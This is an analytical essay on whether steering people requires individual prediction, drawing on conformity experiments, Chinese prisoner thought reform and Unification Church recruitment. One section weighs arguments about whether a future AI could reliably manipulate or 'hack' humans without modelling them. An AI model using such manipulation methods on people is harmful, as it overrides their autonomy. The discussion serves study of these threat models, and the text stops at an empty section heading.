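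Being able to steer people without predicting them also doesn't mean that they are alike. Suppose type C gives in 90% of the time and type D gives in 10% of the time, whatever the approach. If the two types are equally common, the yield is 50%. Knowing someone's type wouldn't change how the controller treats him, so the value of prediction is again zero. But a controller who can't tell the types apart doesn't know whether the person he is talking to is likely to give in.

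Knowing people's types would still help this controller decide whom to invite. The formula leaves out that decision because it assumes everyone gets some treatment. Research on public programmes examines a similar choice between finding the right people and reaching more people. In the models of *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), adding places to a programme that has few can do more good than improving the predictions, even when the predictions explain very little of what happens to people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two using records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. For large improvements, expanding the capacity to screen people had more effect than predicting more accurately. But in the paper's basic model, small gains in accuracy matter most when predictions are very poor or already very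 good, so a programme with almost no idea whom to look for can gain a lot from a rough guess.

These results cast doubt on the common inference that a group that invites thousands of people and keeps a few dozen must have been good at spotting those few dozen. They don't measure recruiters for religious movements, who aren't looking for the unemployed.

### Three ways to do without an individual model

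One way to steer people without predicting them is to make different people respond alike, as the closed camp does in the example. Psychologists call a setting that does this a strong situation. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* defines it as one in which norms, conventions or rituals restrict the differences between people's behaviour, and very few people deviate. A weak situation has no such standard, and people's behaviour reflects their personalities.

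For decades, psychologists assumed on fairly thin evidence that people's behaviour varies less in strong situations. *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered meta-analysis of 25,670 people who had to choose between cooperating and looking after themselves, and found that behaviour did vary less. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* describes a meta-analysis with a similar result for jobs. Conscientiousness had less to do with job performance among people such as nuclear equipment technicians, whose work mostly follows a manual, than among people such as poets.

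But a strong situation can widen the differences between people if it also gives their traits an opportunity to show. Li's *Unlocking Personality* found this in experiments on dishonesty for money. A situation can also lead everyone to refuse, which is uniform behaviour but no use to the controller. All of this evidence is about what people do, and it shows little about what they believe.

Computer scientists have worked out a version of the same idea for online platforms. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits the error of a new predictive model θ, once a firm has put it to use, into two parts:

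PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk is the average prediction error, D(φ) is how people behave under the old model φ, and D(θ) is how they behave under the new one. A firm can reduce the first part by learning more about people as they are, and the part in square brackets by steering them towards behaviour its model predicts well. For example, a video platform might reward creators for making the same sort of video every week.

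*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's power to steer people as the largest average change in their data that any action open to the firm could cause. In the paper's market model, competition and outside options lower this power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. This is consistent with the effort coercive groups put into removing members' alternatives. But a monopoly in the same model has the most power when it can also fit its decisions to each user. A controller can therefore steer people a great deal through their environment without knowing them individually, but individual knowledge can still add to its power.

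Selection is a second way, and people mostly select themselves by staying or leaving. If 100 guests from the invented open setting, 50 of each type, all get a weekend of warmth, on average 30 of type A and 5 of type B stay. If those 35 get a second weekend like the first, and each type's chance of staying is the same as before, between 18 and 19 stay on average. The success rate rises from 35% to 53% because most type B guests left after the first weekend, without the hosts having to identify any of them. Nobody has become easier to persuade, though the hosts could easily believe that their method gets stronger with time.

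Selection can fill a movement with enthusiastic members even if only a small share of guests stay, provided enough people attend. It doesn't help a controller who needs one particular person. If he chose a type B guest in advance, that guest had a 1% chance of staying through both weekends.

The remaining method is feedback, in which the controller tries something, sees what happens and adjusts. In the open setting, a host might start with warmth and switch to argument if warmth fails. If the failed attempt does no harm and the guest stays for the second, the host wins over 64% of both type A and type B guests. That is slightly more than the 60% that a recruiter with perfect knowledge of types wins over in a single attempt, and more than the roughly 52% won over by trying warmth twice on everyone.

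Prediction still helps, because a host who knew each guest's type could use the right approach twice and win over 84% of guests. Feedback replaces some of what a model would provide but takes longer, which is one reason it suits a place that people don't leave. Even in this very simple routine, feedback also gives the host the beginnings of an individual model, because the chance that a guest is type B rises from 50% to 69% after warmth fails.

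### Asch's conformity experiments

The social psychologist Solomon Asch made the best-known measurements of how different people respond to the same environment. In an experiment he reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), he put a male college student in a room with six to eight others who were working for him, and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn.

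People matching the lines in Asch's experiments on their own are wrong less than 1% of the time. When the majority gave a wrong answer, the 123 students in his main series agreed with it 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and some nearly always did. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that 5% yielded every time, and criticizes textbooks for reporting the conformity but omitting the 63.2% of answers that defied the majority.

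The average has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found 33% wrong answers, or 25% when they paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite a rate of 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 25% among Japanese men, and an average of 25% over 44 close replications, most of them with American students. Someone planning another experiment could therefore guess the average for a hundred students fairly well, but would find it much harder to predict what any one student will do.

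Franzen and Mader tested whether intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the five standard personality traits distinguish those who yield. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to holding out, and they think even that result needs replicating. Their personality questionnaire was very short, so better tests might find more. But Asch found that students were highly consistent, and those who resisted at first usually kept resisting. Watching how a student responded to the group's first few wrong answers would therefore have revealed more about him than these tests could.

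Asch also varied the group around the student. One opponent had almost no effect (3.6% errors), two had some (13.6%), and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). Adding more opponents, up to a total of fifteen, made little further difference. When the student had an ally who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority, and even the most compliant students yielded less readily. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the dissenter picked a line that was further off than the majority's.

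In another version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. While he supported them, 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. After he switched, they gave in about as often as students who had never had an ally, so holding out earlier had not made them more resistant. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. If this result applies to real groups, a controller would rather have a doubter recant in public than send him away.

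Asch changed all of these rates by rearranging the people in a room, and he didn't need to know anything about the student being tested. This is the clearest experimental case of steering without individual prediction, and it fits what coercive groups do when they keep doubters apart. But the effect was a rise in the average, and under the same conditions some students conformed on nearly every trial while a quarter never did.

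The conformity was also mostly compliance. Some students told Asch that they had gone along so as not to spoil his results, and many suspected that the majority was wrong even as they agreed with it. A smaller group quickly concluded that they themselves were mistaken. In Franzen and Mader's experiment in Bern, the effect extended to politics. There, 72% of students said trade unions should have more power when the group had said so, compared with 29% when the group had said the opposite. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. But Franzen and Mader recorded what students said in front of strangers in a session of about forty minutes, so we don't know what those students thought about trade unions a week later.

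Dick Anthony complained that Benjamin Zablocki's theory of influence in cults ignored the motives people bring with them. Zablocki (2005) answered that the theory was "mechanism-centered" rather than "person-centered", and used the Asch effect to explain what he meant. A description of how group pressure works leaves out individual differences, and researchers can then use it to find out who resists and why. He also insisted that describing a mechanism is a separate task from showing how often it occurs. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but leaving individual differences out of the theory is not evidence that the mechanism works on everyone.

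### The argument that reliable manipulation does not need prediction

Debates about future artificial intelligence have raised the question of whether steering people requires predicting them. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, argues that brains are partly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their activity grow until exact forecasts are useless, perhaps in less than a second. If so, no machine could simulate a particular person, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. The paper concludes that people are probably harder to "hack" than some writers fear. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, also from AI Impacts, adds that intelligence is much less useful where better predictions are impossible, although the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when a particular case is not.

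Critics replied that controlling something and forecasting it are different problems. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay that uses chaos to make the same case, pointed out that engineers confine a turbulent plasma by correcting it very quickly. In his view, faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings unpredictably if left alone but stands upright if vibrated quickly enough. AI Impacts itself mentions that people might control the weather to some extent by adjusting what they do every day.

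These examples do refute the general claim that control requires a long-range forecast. They tell us less about people. Engineers have excellent general theories of plasmas and pendulums, whereas general theories of persuasion are poor. A pendulum also can't decide that it has had enough and go home. AI Impacts suggested an empirical check that it had not carried out, which was to look at "the most capable brainwashing that humans can perform on each other". Milieu control is the obvious candidate, and the case for the critics' side would go like this:

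1. Milieu control changes what people do and believe.
2. The people who used it lacked accurate individual models.
3. It works reliably on a given person.

Therefore accurate prediction of the individual is not needed for reliable manipulation.

The reasoning is valid as long as "works" means the same thing throughout, and a single well-documented case would establish the conclusion. But all three premises have to be true of that same case, so we can't combine the obedience of prisoners with the ignorance of street recruiters and the devotion of members who have stayed for twenty years. "Reliably" also has to mean reliably for a named person. If it means only a good yield or a steady supply of converts, the conclusion is weaker: a controller can steer some people without predicting them. Even the full conclusion is about what a manipulator needs, and leaves open how much better he would do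 with a good model.

Three findings would count against premise 1. The first is that people drop their new opinions soon after they get out, which would mean they had complied without converting. The second is that those who stayed in a group had been unusually receptive from the start, so that selection accounts for the apparent change. The third is that people who went through similar hunger, fear or loneliness changed just as much without anyone controlling what they heard.

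Premise 2 would fail if controllers had studied particular people, correctly forecast what would move them, and depended on those forecasts for their success. Someone could have used the autobiographies that Chinese prisoners wrote to make such forecasts. A thick file isn't enough evidence of this, because the controller may never have learned anything from it that he could act on. A change of tactics after seeing a prisoner's reaction isn't enough either. The strongest evidence would be that controllers who knew their subjects well got much better results than controllers who followed a fixed routine. A lack of recorded forecasts is only weak evidence for the premise, since an experienced interrogator may judge people accurately and write nothing down.

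To test premise 3, a researcher would have to list the people before the treatment starts and count all of them at the end, including those who left. If many of them don't change, or if similar people come out of the same routine with opposite convictions, the method is not reliable on a named person. A defender can always answer that the method failed where staff applied it badly, as Schein said many Chinese prisons did. That answer is credible only if someone judged how well staff applied the method without looking at the results.

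## Compliance and conversion: what full control of prisoners achieved

Chinese captors had far more control over their prisoners than any religious recruiter could have over a guest. They decided when a prisoner ate and slept, whom he talked to and what news he heard, and he could not leave. Their prisons and camps are therefore the obvious place to test the argument's first premise, that milieu control changes what people do and believe.

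Compliance is doing or saying what somebody demands under pressure, and conversion is a change of belief that lasts after the pressure ends. The two look the same in a cell, because a prisoner who believes a confession and one who is only frightened will both sign it. Researchers could only begin to tell them apart after release. Military psychiatrists and psychologists, including Lifton and Schein, interviewed American prisoners of war during the exchange of 1953 and on the way home. For the civilian prisoners, Lifton and Schein's team also had interviews from three to five years after release.

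Interviews with former prisoners can mislead, whether they take place just after release or years later. A man just released may still be afraid, or may sincerely hold a belief that he will drop within months. Three years later, he lives among people who despise what he said in prison, so he has good reason to insist that he never meant it.

### American prisoners of war in Korea

Julius Segal studied how US Army soldiers behaved as prisoners in Korea. *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)* (Farber, Harlow and West, 1957) reports that, by his criteria, 15% cooperated unduly with the enemy. The strictest standard required active resistance throughout captivity, and 95% did not meet it. Most of the men therefore neither gave the Chinese much help nor resisted them throughout. Some of the collaboration would have happened under any captor, since every past war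 had produced some, as Schein (1963) pointed out in *Roles—Not Rules for the POW*.

Only 21 American prisoners chose to stay with the Communists, while several thousand went home. Farber and colleagues doubted that all 21 had truly converted, and Schein described another reason a man might refuse to leave. The army had told its soldiers to give the enemy only their name, rank and serial number. Nobody could keep that up for years, since even answering a guard's question about food broke the rule. Once a prisoner had broken it, his captors could tell him that his own army already considered him a criminal and that he might as well stay. He could then refuse to leave because he was afraid of going home, without believing in Communism.

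The figure of 21 might be too low as well as too high, because a convert could have gone home and kept quiet. But the interviews gave no sign of a large hidden group, and Schein and colleagues concluded from them that most collaboration involved no ideological change. The indoctrination had not been very effective, although the social control had.

The social control worked by leaving prisoners no one to talk to but their captors. The Chinese removed both the prisoners' official leaders and those the men had chosen themselves, and kept some prisoners completely alone for six months to a year. By then, Schein wrote, a man was desperate to talk even to his interrogator. Some prisoners in Korea maintained a bond by using idioms the Chinese wouldn't understand, and Schein thought this kind of contact was a tremendously powerful source of resistance. Asch's students had likewise resisted group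 pressure much better when one other person agreed with them.

### Airmen and the germ-warfare confessions

The Chinese demanded the most from captured airmen, whom they wanted to confess to dropping germ bombs. They wanted a conversion as well as a signed confession, so the ideal confessor also showed remorse and thanked his captors for his new political convictions.

People often asked Biderman how many of the airmen had confessed, but he wouldn't give a number because he thought the men couldn't be divided into those who confessed and those who resisted. He drew up a scale that ran from refusing any discussion to identifying completely with the captor. Responses between these extremes included writing a confession and then refusing to sign it, filling it with obvious contradictions, admitting a lesser crime, and alternately confessing and retracting. Every airman who came under persistent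 and intensive pressure ended up in this middle range. Biderman wrote that one could truthfully say all of them had resisted or all of them had complied. He thought that in almost every case they had resisted more than they had complied.

The Chinese captors could get nearly any prisoner under sustained pressure to do something he would rather not have done. But none of the few airmen who received the full treatment became the repentant criminal their captors wanted.

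North Korean interrogators, who Biderman thought had not yet learned the Communist way of doing things, got false confessions more quickly and with less effort than the Chinese. He believed that the usual pressures and an explicit demand would have been enough to get a statement for propaganda. The Chinese spent much of their time, up to two years with one man, trying to get airmen to work out the right political attitude for themselves, and almost all of the airmen balked at this. It is hard to credit the confessions to the ideological programme, since the North Koreans got them without it.

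### Debility, dependency and dread

The best-known explanation of why prisoners complied came from the psychologists Farber and Harlow and the psychiatrist West, who wrote it for an Air Force study group on survival training. They described the prisoner's condition as a combination of debility, dependency and dread (DDD). Semi-starvation, exhaustion and disease caused debility. Prisoners were dependent because only the captor could supply food, sleep or company. They dreaded death, pain, never going home, harm to their families and even being unable to satisfy the interrogator.

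In their account, misery alone doesn't make anyone confess. What teaches the prisoner is relief from it, which works in several steps:

1. Relief comes now and then, and he can't predict when. He goes on expecting it, which keeps him from sinking into apathy. A completely apathetic prisoner was a failure from the captor's point of view, because nothing could influence him any longer.
2. The captor gives relief when the prisoner says something he wants to hear, and the prisoner learns to say more of it. Laboratory experiments suggest that habits learned through irregular rewards are especially persistent.
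3. When the prisoner resists, the captor makes conditions worse. This punishes the resistance and also makes the next relief more rewarding.

A man who has been alone for months can find company even in an interrogator's threats. Farber and colleagues thought that an ordinary upbringing made prisoners more vulnerable to this, because it teaches people to talk their way out of trouble. They cited Lifton's finding that many of the prisoners of war who resisted most aggressively had marked antisocial tendencies.

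The captors did not need to understand any of this. Farber and colleagues compared them to animal trainers and sideshow barkers, who can be very good at manipulating behaviour without being psychologists. The captors also did not need to predict how each prisoner would respond, because an interrogator who controls a man's food and hears what he says can use feedback, rewarding the right answers as they come.

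Farber and colleagues thought that prisoners differed greatly in how well they resisted, and that nobody could tell beforehand who would resist best. They also thought that if DDD (debility, dependency and dread) became extreme, a prisoner who survived probably couldn't resist indefinitely. If both claims are right, a method can work on a particular person without anyone predicting how he will respond.

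There are several reasons not to make too much of this claim. The paper predicted only "some degree of ultimate compliance", which could mean a statement the prisoner had half sabotaged, and made no comparable claim about belief. It drew on learning theory and accounts of the prisoners' treatment, without a new experiment. The claim is also hard to refute, because anyone who holds out can be said not to have reached the extreme state. Hunger, illness and the fear of death, which are not part of milieu control, also account for much of the compliance.

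Farber and colleagues were surprised that captors with so much control over their prisoners' surroundings had not converted more of them. One possible reason, on their theory, is that loyalty is a set of responses to particular cues, most of which were missing in the camp. A prisoner's old attitudes would not have been replaced, and would return once he was among familiar people and things. If so, even beliefs he sincerely adopted in captivity should fade at home. The imprisoned civilians provide a better test of this than the soldiers, because some of them sounded like genuine converts when they were released.

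### How a cell produced a confession

Almost all of the American civilians whose cases Schein and colleagues set out to explain had reportedly made damaging confessions, and a small percentage seemed on release to have become Communists. One said that nobody innocent could ever be arrested in China. Another was grateful for such a light sentence. There was no evidence that any of them had worked for the American government, and they later described brutal treatment. Lifton called 15 of the 25 Westerners he studied "obviously confused". They knew that the Communist message had affected them and were trying to decide what they believed. He classed the other ten as apparent converts or apparent resisters.

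One of the apparent converts was a Canadian teacher whom Lifton calls Jane Darrow. She was born in China to Protestant missionaries and spent more than four years in prison. Interrogators kept her in chains and made her stand for up to 36 hours at a time. Within days she confessed to espionage, distorting things she had really done. She didn't believe the confession and hated herself for making it so quickly.

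After pressure had produced a confession from Darrow, her cellmates tried to change what she thought. She identified with one of them, an educated, Westernised Chinese woman who seemed fully convinced of the Communist position and criticised her as backward. During a self-examination, Darrow said that she had led a "parasitic life". The others' enthusiasm surprised her, and she went on to judge her whole past in the same way. At first she was trying to put on a convincing show, but the others noticed and criticised her for insincerity.

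Prisoners found it hard to pretend. Schein reported that the Chinese punished some prisoners more severely for false confessions than for any other breach of camp rules. Pretending was especially hard for Darrow, whose parents had demanded strict honesty and who had always felt guilty easily. She came to despise her "double game" and gradually began to mean what she was saying. Towards the end of her imprisonment, the officials briefly made her cell chief, and she helped get a confession from a new prisoner who, like her, had a missionary education.

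Darrow offered the word "parasitic" herself, and the others in the cell rewarded it without having to foresee that it would lead anywhere. But her account also shows how much depended on the prisoner. Lifton contrasts other prisoners' reactions with those of a scientist he calls Professor Castorp, who gave way readily on ideology because it had never mattered much to him. Castorp kept his respect for accurate observation, and after his release he wanted to return to his research. The comparison is imperfect because Castorp received milder treatment than most prisoners.

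The cell changed Darrow's opinion of her life and of Chinese society much more than her memory of what she had done. She came to think that China was right and that she had lived badly, but she never fully accepted that she had been a spy. "I never accepted this as me," she told Lifton. When she admitted this to the officials near the end, they praised her for her honesty.

### What happened to the beliefs after release

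Lifton met Darrow in Canada three months after her release. On reaching Hong Kong, she had defended her captors to the press and decided to withhold anything that might count against them. At the border, someone had handed her a letter of advice and encouragement from a friend, another Westerner who had left prison earlier and publicly defended his re-education. She gave up her extreme position only gradually.

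Others lost their certainty almost as soon as they crossed the border. Dr Charles Vincent, a French physician who had spent three and a half years in prison, asked Lifton at their first meeting whether Lifton was on the people's side or the imperialists'. But by then Vincent also distrusted the Communists, and he missed the simple, orderly life of the prison. Lifton thought Vincent could give up this longing only as he learned to trust the people around him. Another released prisoner repeated the party's phrases so anxiously, even when nobody had asked, that Lifton suspected serious doubts, and later events proved him right.

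After three or four years, most of Lifton's 25 Western subjects were more hostile to Communism than they had been before their arrest. He counted one lasting convert among them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and had heard of only one or two more among scores of other released prisoners. That is very few for people who had typically spent one to five years under this treatment, although these counts aren't a success rate.

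Lifton thought the experience had changed the others too. He believed that nobody who had been through prison thought reform ever completely lost its picture of the world. This is difficult to check, because he was counting influences that his subjects weren't aware of and often denied. There is better evidence that many of them still felt fear and guilt, and that many also said they had become more sensitive to other people and more confident with them. Lifton compared this benefit to the well-being that people report after surviving almost any severe stress, which would mean that it owed little to what the prisoners had been taught.

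The results for Westerners fit Farber and colleagues' prediction. They also suggest that "compliance" is too weak a word for Darrow and Vincent, who seem to have believed much of what they said while everyone around them was saying it too. They were not converts by the definition used here, because their beliefs didn't last. But Darrow went home to a country where nearly everyone thought she had been brainwashed, and we can't tell from the follow-up interviews whether her beliefs would have faded if people there had left them alone.

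### Why so few foreigners were converted

Foreign prisoners expected to go home, and the political scientist John Wilson Lewis noted in *Preliminary Report on Chinese Communist Indoctrination of Military Prisoners of War* (Lewis, 1963) that this affected their motives. A foreigner's reward for satisfactory progress was release, whereas a Chinese prisoner's was a place in the society outside. The promise of release gives a person a reason to say the right things until he leaves, but no reason to go on believing them afterwards. According to Lifton, international politics did more than a prisoner's progress to determine when he was released, but the prisoners could not be sure of this.

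The Chinese seem to have expected the effects to wear off. Lewis thought they planned to collect their propaganda at release, when some prisoners were willing to denounce their own governments. A belief that lasted a few weeks was enough for that. Even so, the results in Korea disappointed them. The few United Nations soldiers who stayed proved unreliable, and the other side had won over far more prisoners, with more lasting effects.

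China captured about 4,000 Indian soldiers in the border war of 1962, advertised their comfortable conditions and religious freedom, and released all of them by May 1963. Lewis took this as a sign that Chinese leaders had lost some of their faith in mass indoctrination, though he thought pressure from African and Asian governments mattered too. His short report drew on years of reading Chinese statements for other purposes.

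Another possible explanation is that the Chinese lacked time and skill. Biderman judged that many airmen went home before the Chinese could finish with them, and that there were too few trained interrogators. The early attempts were inept. Success in influencing behaviour tripled as the interrogators gained experience, but this doesn't show whether more practice would have produced more believers. Lack of time and skill may well explain why no airman became the ideal confessor. It is a much weaker explanation for the civilians, who had years of treatment, sometimes from staff whom Schein considered unusually skilled.

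### Chinese soldiers with nowhere else to go

If foreigners kept their old beliefs because they had a home to return to, people who would have to go on living under the Communists should have changed more. The Chinese army that fought in Korea put its own soldiers through a similar programme. Researchers at the Human Resources Research Office, a US Army contractor, interviewed about forty of these soldiers after their capture. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi (1959) analysed the results in *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation*.

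A soldier had to know the official doctrine, say that he agreed with it, and use it to explain the smallest details of his behaviour. His comrades criticised him if he fell short, and he could never tell whether they meant it or were acting under the same pressure. Soldiers who failed to speak correctly risked hard labour, prison or worse. One man described a soldier who cried out in his sleep and explained that he had dreamed of a big cat biting him. The political instructor accused the soldier of being a Nationalist spy and shot him.

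Nearly everyone conformed quickly. One man argued about class and capitalism until his superiors locked him up alone for five days. After that he "took the usual course" and said what they wanted. The soldiers generally felt no guilt about conforming. They said they had to, and it never seemed to occur to them that anyone might find this explanation inadequate.

Their inner agreement varied much more. Some sympathised with the Communists' general aims, such as land reform, and found the criticism meetings useful. But only one could be called a dedicated Communist when he was interviewed. Another joined the party but silently left out the part of the oath that required him to give up his family. Abstract doctrine bothered hardly anyone, because few of the men cared about theories of history. They most disliked having to accuse themselves of crimes or describe their feelings. Kirkpatrick and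 Uliassi report that how well a soldier adapted to the system was unrelated to how loyal he was.

The Chinese soldiers had no such home to return to, yet most of them also complied without converting. This counts against the idea that having one was all that protected the foreigners. But the comparison has serious gaps. The interviews missed both extremes, because the men who resisted most strongly had probably gone to labour camps or been executed, and the most convinced Communists would have died rather than surrender. Prisoners talking to Americans also had reason to play down any belief they had held. These men had reached adulthood before the Communists took power, and Kirkpatrick and Uliassi expected younger recruits, who had learned Marxism at school, to accept it more easily. By 1963, however, Lewis was describing Chinese leaders as close to despair about the political training of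 the young.

The unconverted soldiers were still useful to the army. A man who disliked the Communists worked harder and shouted the slogans sooner than his comrades because he was afraid of attracting suspicion. One former Nationalist officer had to write to his old squad, urging them to accept the Communist programme. His own beliefs had not changed, and he was sure the squad would know he had written under pressure, but he also knew they would never follow him again.

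Not knowing what their men believed hurt the commanders only when control broke down. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi concluded that army leaders would find it hard to tell true believers from men making the best of their situation. One soldier came to hate the Communists after a public trial, but joined them when they partly persuaded him of their good intentions and offered him a chance of promotion. He deserted at the first opportunity and said he had never believed them at all.

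## Influence and selection: recruits who were free to leave

Guests at a Unification Church workshop could go home, and most of them did. An outsider could therefore learn something about the workshop by counting who stayed, which is easier than judging whether a frightened prisoner means his confession. But unlike the prisoners held by the Chinese authorities, the recruits had selected themselves. Everyone at a workshop had agreed to come, and anyone still there on the last day had repeatedly decided not to leave. The workshop may have made these people enthusiastic, or they might have taken to the church anyway.

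### Barker's thousand guests

The best count comes from Barker, whose research began when a member of the church asked whether she would study it if it let her in. He was worried that a sociologist was about to lecture on the church knowing only what the press and one disaffected former member had said. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that it took about two years to get terms she could accept. She wanted funding from outside the church and a complete list of its British members, so that she could choose people to interview at random. The church feared that the list might reach journalists or deprogrammers, and eventually gave her everyone's dates of birth and joining but not their full names.

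Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups of people who were not involved. Her samples in 1978 and 1979 comprised 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one, according to Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*.

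To find out how well recruitment worked, Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. According to The Spectator, 4% of all the guests were still full-time members after two years. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

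Barker's evidence is better than any available for the Chinese prisons because she started with everyone who agreed to come and counted those who left as well as those who stayed.

The published figures don't all agree, possibly because writers counted different things as joining. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week, and 5% were still full-time members after one year. The same passage adds that, of the larger group who visited a centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 were in the movement two years later. Guests who agreed to a weekend away had already met members and liked something about them, so they were far from a random sample of young Londoners.

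High turnover also explains a dispute about the church's size. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners contacted the station. The chair of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against cults, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker pointed out that hundreds could have joined without the membership growing, if most of them soon left.

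### Who joined

In *The making of a Moonie*, Barker gives suggestibility and susceptibility a chapter each. A suggestible person will give way to almost any persistent group, while a susceptible person has hopes or habits of mind that suit a particular group and might not suit another.

According to Barker's review of the research, psychologists who compared converts to new religions and former members with the general population found little evidence for some critics' view that converts must be unusually weak or pathetic. Richardson credits her with finding some traits that did predispose people to membership, such as youthful idealism, which sounds more like susceptibility than weakness.

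Comparing members with uninvolved people can show how the two groups differed, but not whether the workshop caused the differences, because members had not only attended a workshop but were also the sort of people who wanted to attend one.

Children born to members offer a rough way round this problem, since they did not choose to join the movement. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort have left. If living among believers were enough to produce lasting commitment in anyone, more of them should have stayed. But a childhood in a Unification family is very different from a workshop, and many of these children presumably had friends and teachers outside the church.

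### Is one in ten a low rate?

Barker thought her figures made mind control a poor explanation of why people became members. Her opponents accepted the figures but thought 4% was high. Michael Langone, a psychologist and prominent critic of cults, and others who share his view compared it with the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades, where about 1% of the audience came forward when called and then went back to their families and jobs. The Unification Church, by contrast, was asking guests to become full-time missionaries. These critics added that no responsible author had claimed mind control works on everybody. In their view, a group practises mind control if it creates certain conditions, whatever the results, even if most people do not join.

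They are right that 4% is a lot for such a demanding life. Few organisations could persuade one guest in 25 to give up a career and stay for two years. But Graham's audience is the wrong comparison, because anyone could walk into a stadium out of curiosity, whereas workshop guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the church. A closer comparison is with everyone who ever visited a centre. The church kept less than half of one per cent of them, which is below Graham's figure, though for a much larger commitment.

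Careful writers such as Lifton and Schein did not claim that the techniques were certain to work. But Barker recalls that from the mid-1970s parents were hearing that the techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse, and that they would have to hire a deprogrammer if they wanted to see their children again. Singer wrote of almost limitless control, and Barker's count refutes claims of that kind.

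If we define mind control by the conditions a group creates, no recruitment figure could show that a group doesn't practise it, but we also couldn't conclude that a group had changed anyone just because it does. We would still have to show that the 40 guests who stayed would have lived differently if they had never gone to the workshop.

### Three explanations of the same hundred joiners

Suppose that 1,000 guests attend a workshop and 100 of them join. At least three different stories would produce that number.

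In the first case, the workshop raised every guest's chance of joining from zero to 10%. In the second, the workshop changed nobody's mind, because 100 of the guests were ready to join before they arrived and would have joined some other way, while the other 900 were never going to join. In the third, 100 guests would not have joined without the workshop but were certain to join once they attended it, and it had no effect on the other 900.

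| Explanation | Joiners if all 1,000 attend | Joiners if none attend | Further joiners if the 900 who declined attend again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's chance rises to 10% | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 were ready to join anyway | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The workshop wins over 100 and cannot move the rest | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that a guest's chance of converting is the same on the second visit as on the first. Barker's count supplies only the first column of figures, which is identical in all three rows, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. We can't infer from her 10% either that the workshop did nothing or that it gave each guest a one-in-ten chance of converting.

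To find out how many guests would have joined without the workshop, researchers would need a control group of people who wanted to attend just as much but didn't get to. With 2,000 applicants, for example, they could admit half by lottery and tell the rest that the workshop was full. Those turned away would still be free to read the church's books, visit its centres and join. Two years later, the researchers would count the lasting members in each half. If there were 40 among those who attended and none among the others, the workshop would account for all 40. It would account for none if there were 40 in each half, and for some if the second number fell in between. A lottery matters because it also balances the things nobody thought to measure, such as how lonely people were in the week they applied.

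Even a clear difference wouldn't show that milieu control caused it, since the guests also heard the church's teaching and enjoyed its hospitality. To isolate the effect of milieu control, the researchers would need a third group who heard the same lectures from the same friendly people but went home every night and could discuss the day with anyone they liked.

A lottery of this kind can't separate the first explanation from the third, because both predict 100 joiners among those who attend and none among those who don't. Researchers could tell them apart only if the same people tried again, or if they found something that distinguished the 100 from the 900 beforehand. Equal chances for everyone seem unlikely, because individual students in Asch's experiments were consistent in holding out or giving way. The real guests were probably a mixture of a few who needed little persuading, some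 who might or might not have joined, and many whom the church could never have recruited.

### Galanter's hundred

Galanter's study of guests in the United States comes closer to identifying what separated those who joined from those who didn't. He gave them psychological tests at different points in the 21-day workshop sequence. Barker gives their number as 104 and notes how similar his results were to hers. According to *Psychological induction into the large-group*, 71% left after the first two days. The 29% who chose to stay felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end, 9% joined.

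These joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group than the people who continued after the first weekend but dropped out later. They were no more convinced of the church's teaching and felt no closer to the group.

Belief and affection don't explain who joined, because people who believed and liked the group equally made opposite decisions. Those with more to go back to left. This suggests that the decision depended on the guest's surroundings, particularly a part of them that the church controlled only while the guest was away from home. The church could keep a woman busy and well liked for three weeks, but she might still have a sister at home who expected her back.

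The groups are too small to support firm conclusions. About 30 of the 104 guests went on, and of these about nine joined and 21 dropped out later. If two or three of the nine had happened to come from close families, the difference might have disappeared. The finding that the two groups held the "same" beliefs is even weaker evidence, because it means only that the tests detected no difference. With groups this small, a standard statistical test will usually detect a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, which for men's heights is about three inches. The joiners could therefore have been noticeably more convinced than the late dropouts without Galanter's tests detecting it.

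Running several tests also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. And a guest with few friends may have just moved to a new city or may find friendship difficult, either of which could make a ready-made community attractive. The result is a good reason to study guests' outside ties in a larger sample, but it doesn't establish that those ties determined who joined.

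### Coming to share a friend's opinions

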